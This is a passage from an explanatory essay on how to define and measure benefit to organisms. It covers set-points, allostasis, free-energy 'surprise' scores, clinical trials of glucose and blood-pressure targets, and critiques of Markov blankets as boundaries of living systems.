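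The reply has two weaknesses. First, calling the captive's physical needs expectations may add little. Sims points out that an expectation found in only one species must be innate, because the environment is the same for every species in it. But if the brain merely represented the expectation, prediction error should revise it like any other belief. Sims suggests that the body itself serves as the expectation, through processes such as metabolism. In that case, the helper would just be measuring physical needs. Second, the reply works better for food than for anything else. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that higher-level expectations are more flexible, and these presumably include expectations of company, space and something to do. An animal raised alone in a small cage with plenty of food may have all its deep bodily expectations met while its other expectations adapt to the cage.

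### Curiosity

Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), offer a different solution to the dark room problem. An agent that has to keep surprise low over a long future needs to understand its world, so it should accept some surprise now in order to learn. Expected free energy includes this incentive, because a plan's expected free energy falls by the amount of information the agent expects to gain from it. Staying in a dark room soon brings no such reduction, because the agent has nothing left to learn there.

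Sun and Firestone ask how long a future this means, since a day, a lifetime and the history of a species would give different answers. They also doubt that learning explains enough, because people replay favourite songs they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient may take the trip of a lifetime with little time left to use anything learned on it. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain the details of riding roller coasters or reading poetry. It still gives a good reason why an animal with an uncertain future would leave an empty room.

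Curiosity helps the captive much less. The figures above already include part of its value. When there is no ambiguity, risk equals average surprise minus the entropy of the outcome, and this entropy is the information the animal expects to gain about its own state. For the captive, foraging has an average surprise of 2.11 and an entropy of 0.61, which gives the risk of 1.50. Torresan and colleagues also subtract a *novelty* term, for what the agent expects to learn about how its world works. But an outcome that can only be "fed" or "hungry" carries no more information than its own entropy, so the novelty term can subtract at most another 0.61. That leaves foraging with at least 0.89, so the captive still prefers the room, at 0.05.

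The captive might leave its room if it could learn something outside. Suppose a foraging trip would also show it which of eight equally likely layouts the surrounding valley has. Learning the layout provides ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information, which lowers the score for foraging from 1.50 to −0.58, so the captive goes. Once it knows the valley, it has nothing more to learn, the score returns to 1.50, and the captive goes back to its room. In a world that keeps changing, it might keep going out. Sajid and colleagues report that exploration can become an agent's main activity when the environment is uncertain and exploring satisfies the preferences it has learned. But a captive in an unchanging room has had no chance to learn to prefer exploring.

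*Active inference* (2019) simulates an agent crossing a frozen lake, a grid of nine squares with a frisbee on one square and a hole on another. At first the agent doesn't know which is where. It scores 100 for reaching the frisbee and nothing for falling into the hole. An agent whose preferences made the frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole averaged 99.9. A purely curious agent, with no preferences between outcomes, averaged 50.0. It was as likely to fall into the hole as to find the frisbee, since either result revealed where both were. When the layout stayed the same, it soon had little left to learn, and its behaviour became purposeless.

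For the same reason, information gain is a poor repair for the definition of benefit. The curious captive leaves its room to learn the valley's layout, and would leave just as readily if the valley contained no food. A helper scored on information gain could keep the door shut and pass in a new puzzle every morning, each providing 2 nats of information, while the animal continued to starve. Variety may well be good for many animals, and a helper could still include it as one good among others.

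## Finding a system's set-points

Each of the three measures needs numbers that its formula doesn't supply: limits for the survival score, set-points for the drive, and a preferred distribution for surprise. The starving captive's preferred distribution came from whatever had happened to it, so hunger eventually counted as good for it. An investigator can look for these numbers by averaging what the system does, disturbing it to see what it defends, asking what evolution favoured, fitting a model to its behaviour, or intervening to see which individuals do better. These methods often give different answers for the same body.

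### Averaging what is observed

The easiest way to estimate a set-point is to record the variable for a while and take its mean. If the hypothetical mammal spends a tenth of its time in torpor at 22 °C and the rest at 37 °C, its mean temperature is 35.5 °C. The animal passes through this temperature only on its way into or out of torpor, so a helper who held it there would keep it mildly hypothermic all year.

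Human blood pressure raises the same problem. In a chapter of *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation* (Schulkin, 2004), the neuroscientist Peter Sterling discusses a normal adult's blood pressure over 24 hours. It hovered around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 when the man dozed in a lecture, and jumped to 150/70 when someone jabbed him with a pin. It reached 170/90 during sex and dropped as low as 55/30 for an hour of the night. Sterling concludes that 110/70 is simply the pressure that meets the most frequent demand. A drug that held the man's pressure there would make it too low for exertion and higher than he needed for sleep.

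Averages also depend on where people live. *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025) compares Pima Indians in a remote part of northwestern Mexico with those in the United States. Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) ranges from about 16 to 36 in the Mexican group and from about 16 to 70 in the American group. A "normal" weight calculated from the American group would partly reflect the American food supply. Restricting the sample to healthy people helps, but as with the vets' reference ranges, someone first has to decide who is healthy.

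### Allostasis

Sterling's interest in blood pressure began in the mid-1960s, when he was canvassing door to door in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland. Many people who answered were partly paralysed by strokes, which were rare in his own community. Joseph Eyer, another biologist and activist, had collected evidence that strokes, heart disease and high blood pressure accompany social disruption, such as migration, unemployment and divorce. In 1988 the two coined the word *allostasis*, meaning "stability through change", for regulation that shifts target values in advance to meet expected demands.

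Insulin is one of Sterling's examples. The sight and smell of food trigger a pulse of insulin before any of the meal's glucose reaches the blood, which prevents much of the rise in blood glucose. In the textbook account, the pancreas responds after the meal has raised blood glucose. Expectation can also raise blood glucose. Cannon reported that Harvard football players waiting for a game had so much glucose in their blood that it spilled into their urine.

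Sterling argues that prediction also saves resources. Blood flow to the muscles rises from about 1.2 litres a minute at rest to about 22 at peak effort. The heart can't supply all of the increase, so the brain diverts some blood from the gut, kidneys and skin. If organs didn't share blood this way, each would need its own reserve, and the body would need a larger heart and lungs to support those reserves.

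A definition of benefit can accommodate this by letting the set-point depend on circumstances. Each term of the drive then becomes w(h − h*(c))², where c is the situation the animal is in or expects. A systolic pressure of 150 mmHg is 40 mmHg too high for a sleeping man whose target is 110, but right for the same man when he is running and his target is 150. The danger is that an investigator may set h*(c) to whatever value h happens to have. The drive would then always be zero, and no state could count as bad for the animal.

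Sterling presents allostasis as a replacement for homeostasis. The 2024 paper *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* replies that such critics are attacking a narrow version of homeostasis that came from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control systems. It argues that Bernard's and Cannon's own ideas are broad enough to include the alternatives. Which side is right makes little difference to a helper, because both can agree that target values move, and the helper still has to find out which movements are healthy.

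### Disturbing the system

A better test is to disturb a variable and see whether the body counteracts the change. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* contrasts a patient whose fever is rising, who shivers under a blanket although his temperature is already high, with an overheated marathon runner, who sweats heavily. According to *Temperature as a Neglected Variable in Cancer*, the feverish body generates heat to defend a higher temperature, while a body heated from outside works to lose heat. Heatstroke is like the runner's case, and *A primary healthcare approach to children with fever* classes it as a failure of temperature regulation. Fever and heatstroke can therefore produce the same thermometer reading, but the body defends the higher temperature only in fever.

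Torpor passes the same test. Florant and Heller (1977), in *CNS regulation of body temperature in euthermic and hibernating marmots*, changed the temperature of the hypothalamus, the part of the brain that controls body temperature. When they cooled it below a threshold, hibernating marmots produced more heat the further it was cooled. The threshold was far lower than in an active marmot, but the regulation was still working. This gives a reason, besides producing good scores, to move the hypothetical mammal's set-point to 39 °C in a fever and 22 °C in torpor.

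A set-point found in this way may not exist as a single value in the body. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* also describes a newer view, in which shivering, sweating and the other responses each have their own threshold, and a fever shifts these thresholds. If shivering starts below 36.5 °C and sweating above 37.5 °C, for example, the test finds a one-degree range in which the body does neither, and a helper can use that range just as well as a single value.

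### The dispute over body weight

A variable can return to its old value even when nothing defends that value. *Set points, settling points and some alternative models* (Speakman, Levitsky and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a lake. When more rain falls, the lake gets deeper, which makes water flow out faster until the outflow matches the rain. When the rain returns to normal, so does the lake's depth, although nothing measures it.

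They apply this to someone who weighs 70 kg and eats and burns 12 megajoules (MJ) a day. On 9 MJ a day the person loses weight, but a smaller body burns less, so the loss stops once expenditure also falls to 9 MJ. If expenditure were proportional to weight, this would happen at 52.5 kg. When the person goes back to eating 12 MJ, the lost weight returns. An observer who didn't know the mechanism could easily conclude that the body had been defending 70 kg.

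This is the *settling point* model, in which weight depends on how much people eat and how active they are. The rival *set point* model dates from 1953, when Kennedy proposed that fat sends a signal to the brain, which compares the signal with a target. Leptin, a hormone discovered in 1994, seemed to be that signal, since people who cannot make working leptin eat enormous amounts and become obese.

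The Minnesota Experiment of the 1940s supports parts of both models. Volunteers on a semi-starvation diet lost a quarter of their weight and then levelled off, as the settling point model predicts. But when the restriction ended, they regained weight quickly instead of drifting back to their old weight on their old diet, which suggests that they were overeating and that something was driving them to regain it. Drugs that make the kidneys pass glucose into the urine are a cleaner disturbance, because people taking them lose energy without noticing. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that these people lose less weight than the missing energy should cause. Since they aren't deliberately dieting, this is strong evidence that the body resists weight loss.

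The set-point model has more trouble explaining why people in many countries have become heavier since the 1980s, or why people gain weight after they marry. Speakman and colleagues object to the explanation that the set-point has moved, because a point that changes with marital status or television viewing is hardly "set". They find a *dual intervention point* model more promising. In this model, the body resists weight loss below a lower limit and weight gain above an upper one, and between the two, weight depends mostly on the environment. The distance between the limits can vary from person to person, so the same environment can make only some people obese.

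The main objection to this model is that obese people often struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, although they should be far above the lower limit. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that some of dieters' hunger comes from knowing they are on a diet. In one study, people who ate freely from foods low in ultra-processed ingredients for two weeks lost about 2% of their weight with no apparent change in appetite. Researchers also don't know whether the body regulates weight, fat, lean tissue, the carbohydrate stored in the liver and muscles, or something else. Speakman and Hall list seven competing models in *Models of body weight and fatness regulation*.

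The choice of model would change what a helper does. A man who weighs 85 kg is 10 kg above his target if he has a set-point of 75 kg, but within the tolerated range if he has intervention points at 60 and 95 kg. On the settling point model, his weight has no target. Until physiologists resolve this, it seems better to leave weight out of the drive and include the variables that excess weight disturbs, such as blood pressure.

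### When the body defends a disease

Chronic disease can be stable, and the body may defend it. During a brief alarm, the brain overrides the mechanisms that would otherwise hold blood pressure down. If the demand lasts, according to Sterling, all of these mechanisms reset to the higher level. The hormones involved also act on the brain to increase the appetite for salt, which helps keep the pressure up. A disturbance test on a patient with chronically high blood pressure would therefore find an unhealthy set-point.

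Sterling thinks doctors should change the demand the body is responding to, because a drug that acts only on the heart or kidneys leaves the brain's signals in place. He describes a diabetic girl who needed emergency treatment 23 times in two years for ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A drug meant to block the effect of stress hormones did not help. Therapists then got her parents to argue with each other directly instead of through her, and the relapses stopped. One child's recovery is weak evidence, but her case illustrates how a variable can look badly regulated when the body is responding normally to a bad situation.

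### Asking what evolution selected for

If disease can capture a set-point, one might look instead for the value that natural selection favoured. To find it, one lists the dangers of too low and too high a value and calculates where the total risk is lowest. Suppose an animal with f grams of fat has a 16/f per cent chance of starving each year and an f per cent chance of being caught by a predator, since fat slows it down. With 2 grams its total risk is 8 + 2 = 10%, with 8 grams it is 2 + 8 = 10%, and the minimum is 8%, at 4 grams. If a harder winter raises the chance of starving to 36/f per cent, the best reserve is 6 grams. *Fatness and fitness* presents a more general model, which likewise implies that animals' set-points should vary with the season and the food supply.

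This method depends on knowing past dangers, which may no longer exist. In the example, removing the predators leaves only the risk of starving, so no amount of fat would be too much. Speakman and colleagues suggest that something similar happened to humans about two million years ago, when tools, fire and group living nearly eliminated the risk of predation. Random mutations could then raise the upper intervention point in some people without making them more likely to be killed. If so, a modern person's upper limit may be an accident, and the limit that selection originally favoured was suited to escaping predators. Speakman and Elmquist (2022), in *Obesity*, start instead from the fact that people with no body fat and people with severe obesity both have serious metabolic problems today. This is more useful to a helper, but it only excludes the extremes.

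Selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, which need not be good for the individual, whether that individual is a bamboo that dies after flowering or a bacterium in Wentworth's E. coli test. The same problem arises for theories that define an organ's biological function by its history of selection.

### Fitting a model to behaviour

The fourth method infers the animal's preferred distribution from its choices. An investigator models an agent with adjustable beliefs and preferences, then finds the values that make the observed choices most probable. The fitted preferences give the preferred distribution.

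*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (Khan and Lowe, 2024) describes an agent on which one could try this. It has two internal variables, energy and socialness, which run from 0 to 1 and fall by 0.03 at each step. It can eat, play or explore, and it dies if its energy reaches zero. When energy falls below a set-point, initially 0.7, the agent observes a "tummy rumble", which it prefers to avoid. A simulated stress hormone can move the set-point and also changes how fast the agent learns what its actions do. If the agent starts to eat at higher energy levels than before, the set-point may have risen, or the agent may have learned something new about the effects of eating. Khan and Lowe can find out which by looking inside the program, which isn't possible with a wild animal.

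More observations of the same choice don't solve this problem, because different pairs of beliefs and preferences predict the same actions. The table gives three versions of the animal that could stay in the dark room or forage. Each is assumed to choose whichever option it expects to have the lower average surprise. The last column shows how much lower the expected surprise of foraging is than that of staying.

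| What the animal believes | Preferred probability of being fed | Advantage of foraging, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Staying leaves it hungry; foraging feeds it 70% of the time | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Staying leaves it hungry; foraging feeds it 90% of the time | 0.908 | 2.06 |
| Staying keeps it fed; foraging leaves it hungry 70% of the time | 0.05 | 2.06 |

All three animals leave the room, and they favor leaving over staying by the same margin. The second has a weaker preference for being fed than the first, but more confidence in finding food. The third prefers hunger and is badly mistaken about where the food is. A helper who attributes the third animal's preference and belief to an ordinary hungry animal will conclude that feeding that animal harms it.

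One solution is to assume that the animal's beliefs are roughly accurate. If foraging actually succeeds 70% of the time and the animal has had plenty of practice, the first pair is the natural choice. But the assumption fails when help matters most, such as for an animal in unfamiliar surroundings or a person who doesn't know their water is contaminated. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. One of them treats every action as perfectly rational, so that whatever the agent does is what it wants.

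Behaviour can still narrow the explanations when combined with other evidence. If the animal's blood glucose is low and it eats as soon as food appears, few people would take the explanation in the third row seriously. That judgement rests mainly on the physiological evidence, and partly on the assumption that animals generally prefer what nourishes them.

### Intervening and seeing who does better

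The most direct way to find a set-point is to change a variable in some individuals, leave it alone in others, and compare how they fare. Doctors have done this on a large scale, often expecting values closer to normal to be better.

Seriously ill people often have high blood glucose, even without diabetes. In 2001 a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit found that using insulin to hold glucose at 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre reduced deaths. A second trial at the same hospital, with 1,200 medical patients, found no reduction in deaths. Many professional bodies recommended the treatment anyway, according to *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults*. *Quantity Over Quality* describes how tight control became a measure of hospital quality for surgical patients in the United States.

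The NICE-SUGAR trial then tested tight glucose control in 42 hospitals. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports that investigators randomly assigned 6,104 adults to a glucose target of 81 to 108 mg/dL or to one of 180 or less. In the second group, staff gave insulin only when glucose exceeded 180, and reduced and then stopped it when glucose fell below 144. Average glucose was 115 in the first group and 144 in the second. Within 90 days, 27.5% of the first group and 24.9% of the second had died, or about one extra death for every 38 patients under tight control. Severely low glucose, 40 or less, occurred in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

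The drive would have been wrong here, giving a much better score to the tightly controlled group, whose patients died more often. With a set-point of 90, the middle of the normal range, and a weight of 1, that group's average glucose scores (115 − 90)² = 625 and the other group's scores (144 − 90)² = 2,916, where a lower score means better condition.

Other trials tested other variables:

- The ACCORD Study Group (2008), in *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, randomly assigned 10,251 patients to different targets for glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the previous few months. The group stopped the intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because more of those patients were dying.
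- Singh, Szczech and colleagues (2006), in *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease*, gave 1,432 anaemic patients a drug that stimulates the production of red blood cells, aiming for either a near-normal haemoglobin level or a lower one. Death, heart attack, stroke or hospital treatment for heart failure befell 17.5% of the near-normal group and 13.5% of the other. The difference in deaths alone could have been due to chance.
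- Young, Saxena and colleagues (2015), in *Acetaminophen for Fever in Critically Ill Patients with Suspected Infection*, gave 700 feverish patients either paracetamol or a placebo. The drug made no clear difference to deaths or to time spent in intensive care.
- The SPRINT Research Group (2015), in *A Randomized Trial of Intensive versus Standard Blood-Pressure Control*, compared two targets for systolic pressure in 9,361 people at high risk of heart disease. Here the lower target saved lives.

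| Variable | Target closer to normal | Comparison | Deaths, closer to normal | Deaths, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose in intensive care | 81–108 mg/dL | 180 mg/dL or less | 27.5% | 24.9% |
| Glycated haemoglobin | below 6.0% | 7.0–7.9% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Haemoglobin | 13.5 g/dL | 11.3 g/dL | 7.3% | 5.0% |
| Temperature in fever | paracetamol | placebo | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| Systolic blood pressure | below 120 mmHg | below 140 mmHg | 3.3% | 4.5% |

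The blood pressure result contradicts the idea that a helper should respect whatever the body defends. Most of these people had lived with high pressure for years, and drugs that overrode it helped them, although Sterling expected such treatment to work poorly.

### What the trials show about proxies

Doctors use glucose and haemoglobin as proxies because they usually reflect how well a patient is doing. An abnormal value can be a cause of illness, an effect of it, or part of the body's response, and correcting the value helps only in the first case. Even then, the treatment may cause other harm. Tight glucose control made dangerously low glucose much more common. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring in critically ill patients* describes a follow-up analysis of NICE-SUGAR in which 23.5% of patients whose glucose never fell too low died, compared with 28.5% of those with moderately low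 glucose. But low glucose was also linked to death in patients who had received no insulin, so it may partly have been a sign of how ill they were.

The trials don't show that high glucose is good for anyone, because they compared treatments rather than glucose levels alone. In ACCORD, Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010) found that the extra deaths under intensive treatment appeared only among patients whose average glycated haemoglobin stayed above 7%, so reaching a low level apparently didn't cause them. The fever trial also doesn't settle whether fever is useful, because paracetamol lowered the average temperature by only about 0.3 °C.

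Newer evidence also casts doubt on NICE-SUGAR's finding that tight glucose control increases deaths. *A Patient-Level Meta-Analysis of Intensive Glucose Control in Critically Ill Adults* (Adigbli, Li and colleagues, 2024) pooled individual records from 20 trials with about 14,000 patients. In hospital, 27.3% died under intensive control and 26.8% under conventional control, a difference that chance could easily explain. Severely low glucose was more than three times as common under intensive control, and no subgroup of patients clearly benefited. These results suggest that lowering glucose to normal adds a risk without saving lives.

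The success of the 2001 trial may have depended on how the hospital fed its patients. Many received early intravenous feeding, which raises glucose. TGC-Fast, a 2023 trial in patients who did not get such feeding, compared a glucose target of 80 to 110 with giving insulin only above 215 (The Bottom Line's *TGC-Fast* summarizes the design). It found no survival advantage for tight control, according to *Intensive Care Unit Acquired Weakness as a Modifiable Organ Dysfunction?*.

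The right target may also depend on what a patient is used to. *Critical care nutrition and the legacy of Rinaldo Bellomo* describes an observational study in which glucose levels that seemed safe for most patients appeared harmful to diabetics accustomed to high glucose. This suggests setting each patient's target from their own history, which would again mean averaging past levels. But when researchers randomly assigned intensive care patients with type 2 diabetes to a glucose target of about 180 to 252 mg/dL or the usual 108 to 180, 29.5% died with the higher target and 24.9% with the usual one. The trial had only a few hundred patients, so the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the higher target.

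### Whether the choice of method begs the question

A man whose systolic blood pressure has been 150 for ten years has an average of 150, and a disturbance test would probably show that his body defends a value close to that. A healthy young adult's average would be nearer 120. If the man refuses medication, we could model him as preferring his present pressure or as not believing it is dangerous. Doctors who lower such a pressure rely on trials like SPRINT because they think that living longer without a heart attack is better for him, a judgement that can't be derived from his blood pressure or the statistics.

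This makes the definition less independent than it appears, but not circular. People can think that early death is bad for someone without having any opinion about blood pressure. A trial turns that broad judgement into a specific number, which can surprise the people who made the judgement, as it did with glucose. An investigator who picks a set-point because it looks right has no such check.

The set-point still depends on which outcome is chosen. In *The optimal glycemic target in critically ill patients*, Tanaka, Yatabe and colleagues combined 37 trials with 27,541 patients to rank four glucose ranges. A target of 144 to 180 mg/dL ranked best for avoiding death and low glucose, while 110 to 144 ranked best for avoiding infection and kidney injury. To choose one set-point, someone has to weigh an infection against a small change in the chance of dying. Counting only deaths would avoid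 that choice, but would again ignore harms that don't kill, such as the painful tooth.

To find a tree's set-point for water, a forester could give matched seedlings different amounts and compare how many survive, how fast they grow and how much seed they produce. Survival, growth and seed production may each be highest at a different amount of water, but most of these measures would at least rule out drought. A rainforest's set-points are much harder to find, because nobody can randomly assign a thousand similar rainforests to different treatments, and a water level that suits the tallest trees may drown the seedlings beneath them.

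## Deciding which system is helped, and following it as it changes

A forester who measures how much water each tree needs has already decided to help trees, rather than their cells or the whole forest. This choice usually seems too obvious to mention, but if a water level that suits the tallest trees drowns the seedlings, someone has to decide which trees' needs count. Some researchers on the free energy principle hope to find a system's boundaries from statistics alone, which would leave less of this decision to the observer.

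### Markov blankets

Their tool is the *Markov blanket*, the set of variables that, once known, make a system's inside and outside statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for reasoning about probabilities. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) adapt one of Pearl's examples. A burglar alarm responds to movement and power surges. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, have agreed to ring the owner if they hear it, but John has tinnitus and sometimes rings when the alarm is silent. Anyone who knows whether the alarm is sounding and how bad John's tinnitus is can work out the chance that John will ring. Also learning whether there was a burglar or a power surge, or whether Gloria rang, would not improve the estimate. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the Markov blanket of John's call.

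For a living thing, the blanket has two parts:

outside → sensory states → inside → active states → outside

The inside does not directly affect the sensory states, and the outside does not directly affect the active states. Other direct effects are possible, but the inside and outside do not directly affect each other. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (Friston, Da Costa and Parr, 2020) applies this scheme to a bacterium and to a brain. In the bacterium, the inner chemistry is the inside, the membrane holds the sensory states, and the protein filaments beneath the membrane are the active states.

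If nature contains such boundaries, an investigator could find the patient by analysing data. Ramstead and others, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, described this as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries".

### Boundaries in a model and in the world

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this confuses a map with the territory. Pearl's blankets show which variables a modeller can ignore, so they are part of the model, just as contour lines are part of a map. The newer literature treats them as physical boundaries, which requires philosophical premises that don't follow from the mathematics.

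They trace the change to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles moved in a simulated fluid until they formed a blob. Friston took the eight most closely connected particles as the inside. He then identified the blanket as the other particles that affected the eight, the particles the eight affected, and any others that affected that second group. The blanket formed a layer around the eight, much like a cell membrane. But Friston had chosen the number eight, and he had counted only electrochemical influences, although the particles also pushed one another around. A different threshold for counting a connection would also have changed the map of connections.

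The same procedure can put a boundary in an odd place. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spine fire and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. If we take the command as the inside, its blanket, and so the patient's boundary, includes the doctor's hammer, because the hammer is another possible cause of the neurons' firing. If the neurons fired and no hammer fell, there was probably a command. A more detailed model that included the tendon and the sensory nerve would move the boundary, but one can always add more detail.

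*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that there is only one concept, used in two mathematical settings, and that one can treat blankets purely as useful descriptions. That position is reasonable for a scientist, but a helper who adopts it still has to choose which description to use, and the blanket was supposed to make that choice unnecessary.

### Which systems meet the assumptions

There is also a mathematical problem. A surface can block direct influence between the inside and the outside without making them statistically independent given its present state. Suppose a cloud of nutrient drifted past a bacterium a minute ago and is still nearby. The receptors on the cell's surface have reset, but its interior still holds chemical traces of the cloud. Someone who knew only the present state of the surface could therefore learn more about the water by looking inside the cell.

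Papers on the principle had used both properties to define a blanket, but Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved that neither implies the other. They also gave a counterexample to the original theorem linking the movement of a system's internal states to the lowering of free energy. Later papers added a condition that removes certain couplings. Together with the ban on direct influence, this condition implies that sensory states cannot directly affect internal states, which makes it doubtful that they are sensory at all. Biehl and colleagues left open whether the theory could be repaired, and noted that their results don't affect models that simply assume an agent that minimizes free energy. The results don't affect the surprise score either, because a helper can calculate it from any probability model of a tree, whether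 or not the tree has a blanket.

Friston and colleagues accepted some of these observations and replied that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, which early papers had not made explicit. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined the simplest suitable class of systems, in which the parts affect one another weakly and in proportion to their states. Only a very narrow range of these systems met the requirements, and those needed symmetric influences between organism and environment. Living things rarely have this symmetry, because they take in food and give out waste.

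Aguilera and colleagues also found that the theory's description of average behaviour can be misleading. In one of their examples, a system spirals in towards its resting point while the average flow points away from it. A helper who used that average to judge where an organism was heading would get the direction wrong.

Defenders have several replies. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, dispute how the critique treats surprise and free energy, but credit it with improving understanding of the theory. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), blankets are rare in small systems but almost universal in large ones, and most physical systems are large. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) points to "soft" blankets that let some influence through, which may suit things like candle flames, which keep replacing their material. *Dynamic Markov Blanket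 Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that blankets that move over time can describe flames and organisms.

These replies may rescue the theory, but they make it harder for a helper to decide which system to help. If almost every large system has a blanket, then a cell, an animal and a forest may all have one, and finding a blanket would do little to narrow down the candidates. Researchers have already applied the method to species and to the whole biosphere.

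### Conflicts between cells, animals and forests

Animal cells often destroy themselves in an orderly process called programmed cell death. This process separates the fingers of a human embryo by removing the tissue between them, and it disposes of damaged cells. Suppose a helper can stop a damaged skin cell from destroying itself. This lowers the cell's chance of dying today from 1 to 0.1, but raises the animal's chance of dying this year from 0.02 to 0.03, since the cell may start a tumour. By the survival formula, the benefit is 0.9 for the cell and −0.01 for the animal. Adding the two gives 0.89 in favour of saving the cell, which is clearly wrong. And since the animal has billions of cells, its own survival will have almost no effect on any sum that gives it the same weight as each cell.

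One reason to side with the animal is that the cell depends on it. *What Drives the Brain?* (Chollat-Namy and Montévil, 2025) describes an organism as a circle of *constraints*, relatively stable features that channel some process. The heart, for example, channels the flow of blood, which feeds the tissues that keep the heart working. This gives a better reason than statistics for treating the animal as a unit. But the cell also maintains itself through its own circle of constraints, so it counts as a unit too. Always siding with the larger system would settle this case correctly, but it would also allow a helper to sacrifice a person for a country.

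The boundary can also be too small. If a helper draws it around the brain, as Da Costa and colleagues say modellers usually do, an infected leg matters only through what the brain senses. Painkillers could then keep those sensations fairly ordinary while the infection spread. Amputating the leg might save the person's life but would send the brain strange signals for months. With the boundary around the whole body, the infection itself raises surprise from the start, so a helper has a reason to treat it early.

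In a rainforest, helping one tree can harm its neighbour. A strangler fig starts life on the branches of another tree, sends roots down to the ground and often kills its host. Cutting the fig away helps the host and kills the fig. Either death is normal for the forest, and the gap left by a fallen tree gives seedlings light. A helper who kept every full-grown tree alive would benefit each of them, but would take the forest out of its normal range of states, because few young trees could grow up.

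Once someone has named the fig, the host and the forest, the formulas can give a separate score for each, but they provide no basis for choosing among them. It is therefore better to report all three scores than to combine them into a single number, which would hide the conflict.

### Growing, dividing and dying

Even when it is clear who the patient is, the numbers that describe it may change. A tree that lives for 200 years might be a seedling for only one. If a model sets the probability of each state to its share of the tree's lifetime, being a seedling has a probability of 0.5% and a surprise of 5.3 nats. Every healthy seedling then looks like a tree in trouble. A model based on seedlings alone would instead count growth as harm. The obvious solution is to compare each tree with others of the same age, just as the set-point for blood pressure can depend on what a person is doing. A height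 of 10 centimetres is then normal for a first-year seedling but very surprising for a 20-year-old tree.

A model of a caterpillar has to include its stage of life as well as its age, because it may turn into a pupa earlier or later depending on the weather. Inside the pupa, much of its body breaks down. A helper who still used the caterpillar's limits would try to prevent this, since an animal that stops eating and loses its muscles seems to be dying. Someone has to know that this breakdown is a stage of life rather than a disease.

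Division raises a different problem. When a bacterium divides, it is not obvious which of the two resulting cells is the original. If the viable set contains only states in which one cell remains intact, division counts as death, and an antibiotic that stops bacteria from dividing counts as saving their lives. If the system being helped is instead the whole line of descendants, a helper may end up maximizing the number of bacteria, which Wentworth warned against in his E. coli test. Treating division as neutral and scoring both daughters from then on seems the most sensible option, but it is a rule that we add to the measure.

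Most Pacific salmon die soon after they spawn. Suppose a helper could give a salmon three more years of life by stopping it from maturing. The survival formula counts this as a large benefit to the fish, while a measure applied to the whole population counts it as a loss. As with the flowering bamboo, a model of the species' normal life would include spawning and the death that follows.

### Whether living things have a fixed range of states

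The repairs so far replace one fixed description with several, one for each stage of life. Some philosophers and biologists doubt that any such list could be complete. In a doctoral thesis at Edinburgh, *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) argues that the free energy principle treats organisms like machines, with lasting parts and unchanging rules. Organisms have neither, on this view, because they constantly replace their material and would fall apart if they stopped, and because what they can do changes in ways that nobody could have listed beforehand. No equation could therefore fix an organism's possible paths in advance. Nave's book *A Drive to Survive* (2025) examines the principle's claim that a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive.

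Chollat-Namy and Montévil make a related argument. Physicists define an object by what stays the same when it changes, starting from a space of all its possible states. Biologists define a species mainly by its ancestry, because the regular features of living things are products of history and can change. New functions add possibilities that were not in the original space.

One of their examples is the brain on psychedelic drugs. Its activity becomes more varied, which should be bad if the brain's task is to keep entropy low. Yet studies suggest that the drugs can help people with depression or addiction. Carhart-Harris and Friston have conceded that the drugs "temporarily breach the free energy principle", but argue that loosening rigid beliefs allows the brain to find a better model, which lowers surprise later. Chollat-Namy and Montévil answer that this explanation still assumes a fixed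 space of options for the brain to search, whereas the disruption may create new ones. On either account, a period of disorder may be good for someone. A helper can allow for this by adding up surprise over a longer time, if the helper's model includes the person's new way of life. If it doesn't, a more successful treatment may get a worse score.

How much novelty matters depends on the variables used to define benefit. In the 1920s, blue tits in Britain began to open milk bottles and drink the cream. Under a list of a blue tit's normal activities drawn up ten years earlier, this would have had a probability of zero, and so infinite surprise. But a measure of the bird's energy reserves would have needed no revision, since cream nourishes a bird whether or not any bird has drunk it before. The argument from novelty therefore seems strong against a single formula for a creature's whole way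 of life, but weak against using body temperature or water content over a few months. However, such basic variables leave out play, company and most of the other things that were missing from the pen and the Homeostatic Room.

A helper can't use ancestry in place of the missing list, because ancestry doesn't show where one patient ends and another begins. It connects a caterpillar to the butterfly it becomes, but it also connects a bacterium to both its daughters and a salmon to its young.

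### Scoring whole paths

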